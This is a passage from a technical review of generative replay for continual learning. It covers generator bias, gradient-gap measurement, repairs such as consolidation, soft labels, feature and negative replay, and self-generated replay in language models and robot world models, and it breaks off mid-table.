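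They argue that this happens in good generators whose sampling method favours likely outputs. Many do this, for instance by drawing from a sharpened version of the learned probabilities. *Neon* exploits the effect by training on the samples and then moving the parameters in the opposite direction. For one strong ImageNet generator, this improved the FID from 1.28 to 1.02 with 0.36% more training computation.

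A Gaussian generator whose only parameter is its standard deviation illustrates both the effect and an exception. Suppose the real standard deviation is 1 and the sampler reduces the output variance by 10%.

| Learned standard deviation | Gradient on real data | Gradient on own samples | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 (too narrow) | −0.26 | +0.11 | negative |
| 1.1 (too wide) | +0.16 | +0.09 | positive |

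Training moves a parameter against its gradient. Real data would widen the generator that is too narrow, but the generator's own samples narrow it further. For the generator that is too wide, following either gradient reduces the standard deviation, so its own samples help.

The proof in *Neon* mistakenly rules out the second case because it assumes that the sampler's preference depends only on how the learned density differs from the ideal one. The preference also depends on the ideal density itself. The argument still applies to generators that lack variety, which are common and matter most for replay. The successful experiments suggest that the tested generators mostly lacked variety. In generative replay, a narrow generator that trains on samples from such a method would lose more variety with each copy.

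### How to measure the gap

A sound measurement needs real old data, so it is possible only in a research benchmark. It would go as follows.

1. **Use the same weights for every dataset.** Measure all gradients on one frozen copy of the solver, then repeat at several points during training on the new task. Switch off dropout and fix the statistics of the normalisation layers, so that the network itself doesn't change between datasets.
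2. **Use real images that the solver hasn't trained on.** A network fits its training images unusually well, so their gradients are small for reasons unrelated to the generator. Split the held-out images of the old classes into two random halves, and generate a third set with the same size and class proportions.
3. **Separate the images from the labels.** Measure the real images once with their true labels and once with the old solver's labels. The difference between these results comes from the labels. Comparing real and generated images that both have the old solver's labels then isolates the effect of the images.
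4. **Compare average gradients first.** For each layer, report the signed cosine, the lengths of the two gradients and the length of their difference. Do the same for the two real halves and repeat with new random splits to find the normal range.
5. **Use enough images.** If each half has *n* images, the expected cosine between their average gradients is roughly $\lVert\mu\rVert^2/(\lVert\mu\rVert^2+V/n)$, where $\mu$ is the true average gradient and *V* the total variance of single-image gradients. If *V* is 1,000 times $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, two halves of 1,000 real images score only 0.5, and it takes 10,000 images each to reach 0.91.
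6. **Add Fisher information to see which weights each dataset depends on.** Follow van de Ven and average over all classes for a few hundred images, squaring each gradient separately. Report the total size of the values as well as the cosine. Two real halves show the highest score one can expect. Randomly reordering one list within a layer shows the score for unrelated values.
7. **Test the actual update.** Multiply the gradient on real old data by the solver's full update, including the new task. Then take the step and measure the real old loss, because the product is only a first-order prediction. If an experiment varies λ, report how far the weights moved, and compare the datasets at the same weights for every λ.
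8. **Check the measure against accuracy.** Repeat the procedure with several generators of different quality. For each one, record how far final accuracy on the old classes falls short of replay with real images. A measure of the gap is useful only if it predicts which generators lose the most accuracy.

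## Repairs that work with an imperfect generator

The old solver's weights, outputs and internal features also hold information about the old tasks, because they depend on the real data it trained on. Most repairs use one of these to make up for what the generated samples lack.

A solver that keeps its old weights when it starts a new task needs much less from replay than one that has to relearn the old tasks, as van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020) found in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*. On MNIST split into five tasks, they shrank the generator, a VAE, to ten units per hidden layer. Its digits became visibly poor, but the solver's accuracy fell only moderately. In another test, replaying one digit for every 128 new ones was enough to beat every method without replay. But when they reset the solver's weights before each task, so that it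 had to relearn the old digits from replay alone, a few samples or poor ones were no longer enough.

Most experiments on these repairs date from 2018 to 2024 and use small VAEs or GANs. Later work has mostly changed the generator's training, as in trajectory replay, or corrected the classifier's features, as in DREAM.

### Weight consolidation alongside replay

Weight consolidation alone barely helps in class-incremental learning, because it doesn't train the solver on old and new classes together. When replay provides that training, the consolidation penalty only has to keep the solver close to weights that fitted the real old data.

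Take a model with one parameter, $\theta$. Its loss on real old data is $\tfrac12\theta^2$, and its loss on new data is $\tfrac12(\theta-2)^2$, so joint training ends at 1. Suppose the generated old data gives the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ instead. Replay then ends at 1.5, too close to the new task's optimum. Adding a penalty of $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$, which pulls the parameter back to its old value of 0, changes the result to

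$$\theta=\frac{3}{2+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, the result is exactly 1, the joint solution. With λ = 4, it is 0.5, and performance on the new task suffers. If the generator were perfect, λ = 1 would do harm by moving the result from 1 to 0.67. The best λ therefore depends on the generator's error, which the learner can't measure once it has discarded the old data.

Wang and colleagues tested the combination in 2020 with their Triple Memory Networks. One network generates images. A second distinguishes real images from generated ones and predicts their class through an auxiliary output. A third is a classifier trained to match that auxiliary output. The penalty uses Fisher values computed on real training data while it is still available. At test time, the system uses the class prediction from the auxiliary output or the third network, whichever is more confident.

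The table shows accuracy over all classes at the end of the sequence, averaged over ten runs. The standard errors of the incremental runs are at most 0.6 points.

| Penalty applied to | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither classifier | 73.81% | 55.70% | 18.18% |
| Separate classifier | 75.45% | 57.32% | 19.55% |
| Auxiliary classifier | 75.28% | 59.80% | 25.36% |
| Both | 77.08% | 61.24% | 28.08% |
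| Joint training | 88.72% | 77.82% | 49.88% |

Consolidating both classifiers closed 22% to 31% of the gap to joint training. On ImageNet-50, it brought the method within a point of iCaRL, which stores real images.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to information from the real data, which the Fisher values preserve. This is plausible, but the ImageNet-50 results suggest something else also contributed. Consolidating the auxiliary classifier added 7.2 points, while consolidating the separate classifier added only 1.4. The auxiliary classifier supplies the separate classifier's training targets, and its loss also helps train the generator, so some of the gain may come from better labels and better images. Running every version with the same fixed generator would separate these effects.

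The benefit of the penalty doesn't seem to depend on using Fisher information in particular. Synaptic Intelligence, which scores each parameter by how much its changes affected the loss during training, raised accuracy on SVHN to 75.58% when applied to both classifiers. Neither penalty covers the output layer, which grows with every task. This layer trains only on generated images for old classes, so it can still learn the domain shortcut.

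### Rank-1 consolidation of a diffusion model

Consolidation can also protect the generator. A different group, also Wang and colleagues, tried this with diffusion models in 2025. Because one direction dominated the empirical Fisher matrix of their small MNIST model, they penalise movement along a single direction, the average gradient $\mu$:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,c\,\big(\mu\cdot(\theta-\theta^*)\big)^2\qquad\text{with}\qquad c=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu\cdot g)^2\big]}{\lVert\mu\rVert^4}$$

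where $g$ is the gradient on one noisy image. A matrix built from a single direction has rank 1, hence the name. For each task the learner stores one vector and one number, about as much as for the diagonal. Unlike the diagonal penalty, it allows parameter changes whose effects on the old loss cancel out.

They added the penalty to generative distillation, in which the new model is trained to match the old one's noise predictions on generated images. The table gives the final FID, averaged over tasks. The ImageNet runs use all 1,000 classes at 32 by 32 pixels, split into 20 tasks.

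| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New data only | 102.6 | 104.0 | 115.4 | 265.9 |
| Rank-1 penalty without replay | 65.2 | 96.9 | 120.0 | 74.3 |
| Distillation | 10.1 | 19.1 | 61.2 | 69.0 |
| Distillation and diagonal penalty | 14.3 | 27.7 | 72.6 | 73.8 |
| Distillation and rank-1 penalty | 7.6 | 15.4 | 50.5 | 48.5 |
| Joint training | 2.6 | 5.7 | 23.3 | 11.7 |

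On all four datasets, the average FID was worse with the diagonal penalty than with distillation alone, and better with the rank-1 penalty. On ImageNet, a task's FID rose by an average of 46.2 after the model had learned the task with distillation alone, compared with 15.2 with the rank-1 penalty. These averages come from three runs and have standard errors of 12.9 and 4.8, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. With distillation alone, the average FID on ImageNet started to climb steeply around the tenth task, as one would expect if copying errors build up, but it rose only gradually with the rank-1 penalty.

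The theory behind the method is weaker than the results. It assumes that at high noise levels the model is a linear map $A$ that should turn an input $x$ into $\gamma x$, so the gradient for that input is proportional to $(A-\gamma I)\,xx^{\top}$. The proof mistakenly replaces the matrix $xx^{\top}$ with the number $\lVert x\rVert^2$, which makes all gradients point the same way. With the correct matrix, two inputs at right angles give gradients at right angles. So Wang and colleagues measured the dominant direction in a few small models but haven't proved that it must appear.

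It may not appear in other kinds of generator either. In a VAE, the leading direction accounted for only about half of the total, compared with roughly 99% in the diffusion model at high noise. Wang and colleagues also measured only image quality, so it is unclear how much a classifier would gain.

### Soft labels from the old solver

The old solver gives each generated image a probability for every old class. Replay can keep only the most likely class, called a hard label, or all the probabilities, called a soft label. Suppose a blurred digit gets raw scores of 6 for "3", 5 for "5" and 1 for "8". The probabilities are 73%, 27% and 0.5%, but a hard label records only that the digit is a 3. Many methods also divide the scores by a number called the temperature before computing the probabilities. A temperature of 2 gives 59%, 36% and 5%, which puts more weight on the second and third most likely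 classes.

Van de Ven and Tolias (2018), in *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning*, compared both kinds of label on two benchmarks. The first split MNIST's digits into five pairs. The second had ten tasks, each with a different fixed shuffle of the pixels, and the solver had to identify both the digit and the shuffle.

| Old-task training data | Digit pairs | Shuffled pixels |
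| --- | --- | --- |
| New images, soft labels | 24.17% | 22.64% |
| Generated images, hard labels | 91.24% | 92.19% |
| Generated images, soft labels | 91.84% | 96.38% |
| Joint training | 97.93% | 97.59% |

On the shuffled images, soft labels closed more than three quarters of the gap to joint training. On the digit pairs, they added 0.6 points, which could be chance given standard errors of about 0.3 on each score. The low scores of Learning without Forgetting, in the first row, show that soft labels can't replace inputs that resemble the old data.

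Soft labels should matter most when the generator produces many images that fall between classes. Van de Ven and colleagues chose soft labels for this reason in 2020, and removing them from the full method lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100. But if the old solver is confidently wrong about an image, the soft label is almost the same as the hard one.

A more basic limit is that the old solver has no output for the new classes. If 4 is an old digit and 9 a new one, a generated image halfway between them may get the label "95% 4, 5% 7". That label doesn't help the new solver place the boundary between 4s and 9s. Soft labels improve the boundaries between old classes, where errors in the generator's density do the least harm.

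### Replaying features instead of images

Feature replay generates the activations of a hidden layer instead of images and feeds them directly into the layers above. These activations have fewer dimensions and a simpler distribution than photographs. An image generator also has to reproduce texture, lighting and background, most of which the classifier's upper layers don't use.

Brain-inspired replay (van de Ven et al., 2020) pretrains the convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and then freezes them. A VAE that shares its encoder with the classifier generates the features these layers would produce. It samples latent codes from a separate Gaussian for each class, so the learner can generate examples of any class and keep the classes in the right proportions. The decoder also switches off a different random set of units for each class, which reduces interference between classes.

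On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, brain-inspired replay combined with Synaptic Intelligence reached 34.4% final accuracy, compared with about 10% for ordinary generative replay and 50% for joint training in the 2022 comparison. Replaying features had the largest effect of any single change, but the changes together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Measured in a common feature space, samples from brain-inspired replay were more realistic and more varied than those from ordinary replay.

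Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Generative Feature Replay For Class-Incremental Learning*, tested how far up the network replay should start. They split CIFAR-100 into four tasks of 25 classes and trained a ResNet-18, which has four main blocks. A GAN generated either whole images or the features output by one of the blocks.

| What the generator produces | After task 2 | After task 3 | After task 4 |
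| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 37.7% | 17.8% | 9.7% |
| Features after block 1 | 41.6% | 26.5% | 20.1% |
| Features after block 2 | 41.0% | 26.5% | 20.0% |
| Features after block 3 | 51.1% | 37.0% | 26.6% |
| Features after block 4 | 57.6% | 48.2% | 41.5% |

The network scored about 81% on the first 25 classes. If it had ended up recognising only the newest 25, with the same accuracy, it would have scored about 20% across all classes. Replaying features from the first two blocks was therefore no better than forgetting every earlier task, and replaying images was worse, so only the deeper features were useful.

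Liu and colleagues suggest that deep features are easier to generate, and that replaying features from lower in the network makes it harder to keep the classifier from favouring the newest classes. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The loss that preserves old features also moved to a different layer each time, so part of the improvement may come from protecting more of the network.

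That loss is necessary because features change meaning when the layers below them change. A generator trained to produce the old network's features for "horse" is useless if the new network represents horses differently. Liu and colleagues train the new feature layers to match the old ones on the new task's images. Freezing the layers, as in brain-inspired replay, is safer but makes it harder to learn inputs unlike those the layers were trained on, such as van de Ven and colleagues' example of images that lack the statistics of natural photographs.

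In Liu and colleagues' method, only the final layer trains on old and new classes together, so the layers beneath it never learn to separate new classes from old ones. The local classification loss of *Always Be Dreaming* has the same drawback. Replaying lower in the network would train more layers to separate them, but the table shows how quickly the generator fails there.

Feature replay also strengthens the argument that generators save memory. The feature GAN takes up 4.5 megabytes, as much as 24 ImageNet photographs stored as raw pixels at 256 by 256. Storing 20 such photographs for each of 100 classes takes 375 megabytes, though ordinary JPEG files would be perhaps a tenth of the size. On CIFAR-100, 2,000 raw images take only 6.2 megabytes, so the saving there is small.

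A simple generator can be enough for replaying features. Liu and colleagues also modeled each class with a single Gaussian, which roughly matched one version of iCaRL on 100 ImageNet classes, though the GAN did better.

### Passing samples through the old autoencoder again

Generated features can still differ from real ones. A VAE generates features by decoding random codes, and some of these codes are unlike any that the encoder produces for real data. The decoder has had little training on such codes, so it usually reconstructs real inputs better than it generates new samples.

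Khan, Cygert and colleagues (2023) exploit this difference in *Looking through the past*. They encode each generated feature vector with the old encoder and decode it again, often repeating this for ten or more passes, before training the new model on the result. This brings the samples closer to the VAE's reconstructions of real data.

They also add two losses that compare codes. The first penalises any difference between the code of a real input and the code obtained by decoding and re-encoding it. This trains the encoder to reverse the decoder, which repeated passes depend on. The second keeps the new encoder's codes for replayed samples close to the old encoder's.

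The experiments started from brain-inspired replay, with a feature extractor trained on the first 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and then frozen. The other 50 classes arrived in 5, 10 or 25 tasks. The table gives average incremental accuracy.

| Method | 5 further tasks | 10 further tasks | 25 further tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain-inspired replay | 54.52% | 51.16% | 44.95% |
| With Synaptic Intelligence | 57.18% | 52.40% | 47.71% |
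| With repeated passes and code matching | 59.05% | 57.97% | 53.75% |

The gain over brain-inspired replay grows from 4.5 to 8.8 points as the number of tasks rises, which suggests the changes slow the build-up of copying errors. Khan and colleagues report a single joint-training accuracy of 64.7%. If it covers all 100 classes, the remaining gap looks smaller than it is, because the other figures include earlier stages with fewer classes.

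Too many passes may make the samples of a class too similar. Suppose each pass halves a sample's distance from the realistic region but also shrinks the differences between samples of a class by 5%. After ten passes the distance is almost zero, but only 60% of the variety is left, and after 20 passes only 36%. Khan and colleagues found that the distance between generated and real codes stopped improving beyond some number of passes.

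The journal version, *Looking Through the Past* by Khan, Cygert and colleagues (2024), reports that a few passes lowered accuracy and only a larger number raised it. The example above doesn't explain this. They recommend searching for the best number for each dataset and way of splitting it, but a learner that sees each task only once can't run this search.

In the same version, the full method's features were more realistic and more varied than those of brain-inspired replay, so the passes didn't seriously reduce variety overall. But the passes can't restore variety that the old VAE never learned, because every pass uses only that VAE.

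### Generated data as negative examples only

Graffieti, Maltoni and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Negative Replay for Continual Learning*, accept that the generated data is poor and use it only as negative examples for the classifier. A generated 3 may be too distorted to improve the classifier's recognition of 3s, but it can still serve as an example of something that isn't an 8.

With cross-entropy, the gradient for a class's raw score is the predicted probability minus the target. Suppose the classifier is learning 8s and assigns a generated 3 probabilities of 50% for 3, 30% for 8 and 20% for 5. The gradients are −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2, so ordinary replay raises the score for 3 and lowers the other two. Negative replay keeps only the +0.3 for 8, the new class, and sets the other two gradients to zero.

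This makes mistakes between old classes harmless. If the image's label were 5 instead of 3, the gradient for 8 would still be +0.3. The output weights for 3 also stay as they were after training on real 3s. In the main version of the method, the learner gets the same result by restoring the old classes' output weights after each task, but the replayed data can still change the features.

Graffieti and colleagues tested this using a VAE that generates features on CORe50, a set of short videos of 50 objects. They used one sequence that introduced the objects over nine tasks and another with 391 tasks, each a single video of one object, where objects could reappear in later tasks. These are the final accuracies.

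| Negative examples | 9 tasks | 391 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.99% | 52.71% |
| Random features | 64.05% | 58.85% |
| Generated features | 68.87% | 61.46% |
| Real features | 68.60% | 67.93% |

Ordinary replay of the same generated features was worse than no replay. Its accuracy averaged 34.05% over the nine tasks, compared with 41.68% without replay and 44.63% with negative replay. After 391 tasks, its accuracy was about 30 percentage points lower than without replay.

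Random features achieved about 40% of the generated features' gain over nine tasks and 70% over 391, even though they contain almost nothing about the old classes. This is probably because a classifier training on a single object can reduce its loss by raising that object's score for every input, and almost any negative example discourages this. With 391 tasks, most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on how well the generator had captured the old data.

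The benefit of negative replay nearly disappears when each task has many classes, because these already serve as negative examples for one another. On ImageNet in 25 tasks of 40 classes, negative replay averaged 32.74%, compared with 31.91% without replay. Ordinary replay is the better choice when the replayed data is good. On the nine-task CORe50 sequence, ordinary replay of real features gave more than 70%, slightly more than using the same kind of data only as negatives. The generator tested on that sequence trained for only four passes over each task's data, so a better one might have made ordinary replay worthwhile.

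### Keeping some real or compressed data

Where privacy rules allow, keeping a few real examples can correct all four kinds of error. For instance, DREAM gained more than three points on CIFAR-100 when a tenth of the old-class data was real.

The gain from storing real images depends heavily on how the method uses them. Wang and colleagues collected results on ImageNet-50 for methods that may store 20 images per class. Storing images raised DGMw's accuracy from 32.14% to 36.87% after 30 classes, but only from 17.82% to 18.84% after all 50. With the same allowance, iCaRL reached 28.98% and EEIL 11.80%. iCaRL assigns an image to the class with the nearest average features, which may make it less prone to favour new classes than an ordinary output layer.

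A learner can store activations from a hidden layer instead of images, as in the real-data runs of Graffieti and colleagues. With ordinary replay, 20,000 stored activations raised average accuracy on ImageNet from 31.91% to 38.02%, while generated activations lowered it to 18.29%.

An autoencoder is a compromise between stored images and a generator. The learner encodes real images, stores the short codes and decodes them for replay. In 2025 Khademi Nori and colleagues proposed such a method, autoencoder-based hybrid replay. For example, a CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 bytes of raw pixels, while a code of 64 four-byte numbers would take 256 bytes. The space for 2,000 images would then hold 24,000 codes, almost half of the training set, though the decoder also needs space.

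Because each code comes from a real example with its true label, this approach avoids wrong labels and can keep the class proportions right. It misses few regions of the data if the store is large. The main remaining error is distortion, since the decoder blurs the images. If the decoder keeps training, it may also stop decoding the old codes correctly, so it has to stay frozen or learn to reproduce its earlier output.

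Decoded images can also reintroduce the domain shortcut, because only the old classes would have the decoder's blur. Passing every new image through the same autoencoder, in training and at test time, would remove that cue but would also lose some detail. Storing codes also doesn't solve the privacy problem, because anyone with the decoder can rebuild the stored images.

### What each repair stores and corrects

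Each row below compares results from a single benchmark. The measures differ between rows, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable.

| Repair | What the learner keeps besides the generator | Errors it reduces | Best evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight consolidation of the classifiers | Old weights and an importance value for each | Effects of missing regions and distortion | ImageNet-50, final accuracy: 18.18% to 28.08% |
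| Rank-1 consolidation of the generator | Old weights, one gradient vector and one number per task | Distortion that builds up over copies | ImageNet in 20 tasks, FID: 69.0 to 48.5 |
| Soft labels | Old solver | Wrong or overconfident labels between old classes | Shuffled MNIST, final accuracy: 92.19% to 96.38% |
| Feature replay | Frozen or slowly changing feature layers | Distortion and missing regions | CIFAR-100 in four tasks, final accuracy: 9.7% to 41.5% |
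| Repeated passes and code matching | Old encoder | Distortion | CIFAR-100, 25 further tasks, average incremental accuracy: 44.95% to 53.75% |
| Negative replay | Old output weights | Effects of wrong labels and distortion on old classes | CORe50 in nine tasks, average accuracy: 34.05% with ordinary generated replay, 44.63% with negative replay |
| Some real data | Images, features or codes | All four, as far as the store covers the old data | CIFAR-100 with DREAM, average incremental accuracy: 69.73% to 73.21% with 10% real data |

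## When the model replays its own output: language models and robots

A language model can be both solver and generator. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes by drawing tokens from those probabilities one at a time. Its text therefore follows exactly the distribution it has learned, unless something alters the sampling. A separate generator is not guaranteed to match what the solver has learned, because it may fail to produce inputs that the solver handles well.

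Training a language model on its own output to prevent forgetting predates today's large models. LAMOL, which Sun, Ho and Lee proposed in 2019, trains one language model both to solve each task and to write examples of it when given a special token. Before a new task, the model writes examples of the old ones and then trains on them as if they were real. In 2024, Jianheng Huang and colleagues introduced self-synthesized rehearsal, which prompts a large language model to write its own replay data.

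### Matching the old model and matching the old data

Let $p_{\text{old}}$ be the model's distribution over texts before the new task, and $p_\theta$ its distribution during training on that task. *Forgetting in Language Models*, a study from May 2026, shows in a few lines what replaying the model's own text does. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{old}}}\big[\ln p_{\text{old}}(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{old}}}\big[-\ln p_\theta(x)\big]$$

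The first term doesn't depend on $\theta$. The second is the usual training loss of a language model, measured on texts that the old model generated. Minimising that loss therefore minimises the divergence from the old model, which is zero when the model hasn't changed.

The full Fisher information matrix approximates this divergence for small parameter changes. With enough samples, self-generated replay therefore works like a weight consolidation penalty that uses the whole matrix instead of only its diagonal, without the learner having to compute or store the matrix.

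The distance to the real old data is a different quantity. If $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the real texts, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_{\text{old}})+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\ln p_{\text{old}}(x)-\ln p_\theta(x)\big]$$

The first term is the old model's error, which self-generated text can't correct. The second is the drift from the old model, measured on real text. Replay limits drift on text the model generates, so it limits drift on real text only as far as the two kinds of text overlap.

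Suppose the real data always gives the correct answer to a question, while the old model gives it 70% of the time. Self-generated replay trains the new model to stay at 70%, whereas joint training would push it towards 100%. A test that counts only the most likely answer would show no forgetting in either case. A model can therefore keep all of its old behaviour and still fall short of the joint training that a perfect generator would allow. *Stabilizing language models under continual learning via condition-anchored distillation* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also separates the old model's error from the new model's drift away from the old one. For any score between 0 and 1, it bounds the new model's departure from the truth by the sum of the two.

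Replaying real old text can help a model learn the new task as well as retain what it learned before. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that mixing generic web text into the training of a model with 150 million parameters made the new task's data up to 1.87 times as efficient. They replayed real text, so it remains unclear whether a model's own output would also help.

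### Self-generated and real replay compared

*Forgetting in Language Models* adds a replay term to the new task's loss:

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{replay}}$$

The replay term is either the usual next-token loss, which treats each replayed token as the only right answer, or the KL divergence between the old and new models' predictions at each position. These correspond to the hard and soft labels of image replay. On self-generated text, both have the same gradient on average, but the KL gradient is less noisy because it compares probabilities for the whole vocabulary. When Li and colleagues trained on identical generated texts with each kind of target, soft targets gave an average final loss of 0.237 and hard targets 0.291.

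In the study's simplest experiment, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. Without replay, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. When a frozen copy of the model generated problems from the earlier tasks for replay, the forgetting disappeared. The setup is close to the ideal case for generative replay because the texts are short and follow a fixed format, and a small model can learn the rules that generate them.

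A more realistic experiment used a model with 205 million parameters, trained first on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and then on 10 million tokens of mathematics.

- Ordinary training learned the mathematics well but forgot some of the general text.
- LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, learned less and forgot more.
- The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, and self-generated text worked about as well as the real web text.
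- The next-token loss on replayed text did slightly worse than the KL penalty.

This is the strongest evidence in the study that a model's own samples can replace its old data. But the conditions were favourable, because there was only one new task and the researchers chose a very low learning rate and a strong penalty (λ = 10) to minimise forgetting.

In further experiments with smaller models, a low learning rate reduced forgetting even without replay, but training took many more steps. With replay, the models could use a high learning rate and reach the same loss on the new text much sooner, without much forgetting.

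The researchers also taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Chat models learn to answer prompts and may be unable to write realistic ones. But when given only the marker that begins a text, this model wrote documents like those in its original training data, including a medical abstract, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. Replaying such documents with the KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge, though these tests don't measure conversational skill.

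Text from the training data of OLMo 3, a different model, worked equally well with the KL penalty, but with the next-token loss it made forgetting worse than no replay at all. The two mismatches explain this difference, because the next-token loss trains the model to imitate a new source, while the KL penalty uses text from that source only to compare the old and new predictions. Masip and colleagues' distillation results for diffusion models likewise suggested that the training target matters more than the quality of the replayed sample.

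### When the model has no room left

Replay can't preserve everything if the model lacks the capacity for both old and new knowledge. Estimates cited in *Forgetting in Language Models* put the capacity of modern language models at 2 to 4 bits per parameter. For a model with 6 million parameters, that is 1.5 to 3 megabytes.

The researchers trained two models of this size mainly on English and then on Spanish, with a KL penalty on self-generated text. The first stage used 20 tokens per parameter for one model and 17,000 for the other. The model trained on fewer tokens improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The model trained on more tokens could get better at one language only by getting worse at the other, and λ determined how much worse.

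Better replay data wouldn't remove this trade-off, because small models trained to convergence on mixtures of English and Spanish also couldn't reach a low loss on both languages. A model with replay may therefore forget even if its generator is perfect. This limit on small models could matter in practice because developers train some of them on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheaper to run. But most of the study's experiments used models with 46 million parameters or fewer, and replay affected forgetting more than size did.

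### Sampling settings and rare facts

A model's text is guaranteed to follow the model's own distribution only when sampling is unaltered. Suppose the next token is A, B or C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

| Sampling method | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Temperature of 0.5, which favours likely tokens | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Top-p of 0.9, which keeps the likeliest tokens up to 90% in total | 67% | 33% | 0% |
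| Greedy, which always takes the likeliest token | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With hard targets, training on top-p samples teaches the model that C never occurs, and each further round can remove more options. Soft targets still include C's 10% probability, but no replayed text continues from C, so replay doesn't directly preserve what the model would have written after it.

Even unaltered sampling misses rare knowledge. *Forking* (2026) notes that language has a long tail of rare events that a finite sample covers poorly. If a fact appears in one of every 100,000 texts that a model writes, a replay set of 10,000 texts has a 90% chance of leaving it out.

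*Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested recall of such facts over 100 tasks. Before each new task, a 4-billion-parameter model generated 300 replay texts, each prompted by a special token. It was then trained to match its predictions from before the task on those texts. The table shows the share of all facts the model could still recall after the last task. In the last row, the model also merges each task's LoRA update into the main weights and starts a new one.

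| Training | Random symbol pairs | Invented facts | Unfamiliar real facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New data only | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Self-generated replay | 4.2% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Replay and merged updates | 16.6% | 32.4% | 48.2% |

The model learned nearly every fact when that fact first appeared in training, so the low scores reflect forgetting. Before the last task there were 9,900 earlier symbol pairs, and 300 texts could cover at most about 3% of them. Random pairs are the hardest case because the model can't work out one pair from another. In the arithmetic experiment, a few hundred sums could represent the whole task.

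Zhang and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.9 with a temperature of 1.5. In one comparison, with only three runs per setting, lowering the temperature to 0.7 barely changed average recall (21.2% against 20.8%) but raised the standard deviation between runs from 2.1 to 7.9 points. They suggest that low-temperature text concentrates on a few kinds of example, so the result depends on which ones a run produces.

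### Prompts decide what replay protects

A prompt steers the model towards one part of its knowledge. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the special token had appeared only with the facts from the task sequence, so prompting with it produced more texts of that kind. This did not protect the model's general abilities, and its average score on four tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell from 69.4% to about 13% after training on either set of natural-language facts, even with replay, merged updates and a weight penalty.

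Better prompts can recover much more. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 160 million parameters on invented biographies and then on biographies of other people. Half of the second training set was replay generated by the model itself. When the prompt for replay was a special token, as in LAMOL, the model could reproduce 5.95% of the old facts exactly. When the prompts were the short passages from the new biographies that the model's attention layers weighted most heavily, it could reproduce 29.84%. With randomly chosen passages, it could reproduce only 3.14%.

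The method looks for words that old and new facts share, such as a first name, which may prompt the model to write about an earlier person with that name. However, recall of the new facts was lower, at 71.41% compared with 85.33% for the special token. The method's benefit was also much smaller for a pretrained model with 0.6 billion parameters that trained on legal texts. That model scored 40.17% on the non-legal part of a general knowledge test, compared with 38.87% with the LAMOL prompt and 22.49% without replay.

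Another option is to store real prompts and discard the answers. Li and colleagues kept 64 prompts per old task and had the old model complete them using greedy decoding. Their models learned to solve school mathematics problems, then to summarise and write creatively. The table shows accuracy on the mathematics problems.

| Model | Before the later tasks | Afterwards, without replay | Afterwards, with replay |
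| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3% | 10.1% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.2% | 30.4% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.8% | 8.4% | 74.3% |

All three models used the required answer format in at least 88% of responses with replay and almost never without it. The smaller models still lost much of their ability to find the right answer. This may be because the 64 replayed solutions all demonstrate the format but contain only a little of the reasoning needed for other problems. The largest model kept both the format and the ability, but its run is an archived one that the paper lists separately, so size may not be the only difference.

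A model can also propose tasks and then write examples of them, as in *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026). This reduced forgetting but led to smaller gains on the new task, perhaps because replay took up 59 of the 256 training examples. When some original data is available, developers can combine it with generated data. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose training mixed part of the base model's original post-training data with new text from the unmodified base model.

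### Robots that generate their own demonstrations

A world action model predicts both a robot's next actions and what its cameras will see, so it can generate a demonstration of an old task without moving the robot. *World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays* (Govind, Reilly and colleagues, June 2026) presents a method that does this, called REGEN.

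1. Give the model the written instruction for an old task and a real camera image from the new task.
2. Let it predict 16 actions and the image that should follow them.
3. Feed the predicted image back in as the next observation, and repeat.
4. Stop when the model's own estimate of success stays above 0.99 for three steps and reaches 1 at least once, or at a time limit.
5. Train on ten such demonstrations per old task together with real demonstrations of the new one.

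Govind and colleagues tested REGEN on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. The robot learned six tasks together and then four more one at a time. The table shows the average success rate on each task from the time the robot learned it to the end of the sequence. The columns are groups of tasks that differ in the objects, the goals or the layout of the scene.

| Replay data | Objects | Goals | Layouts |
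| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.9% | 10.3% | 10.8% |
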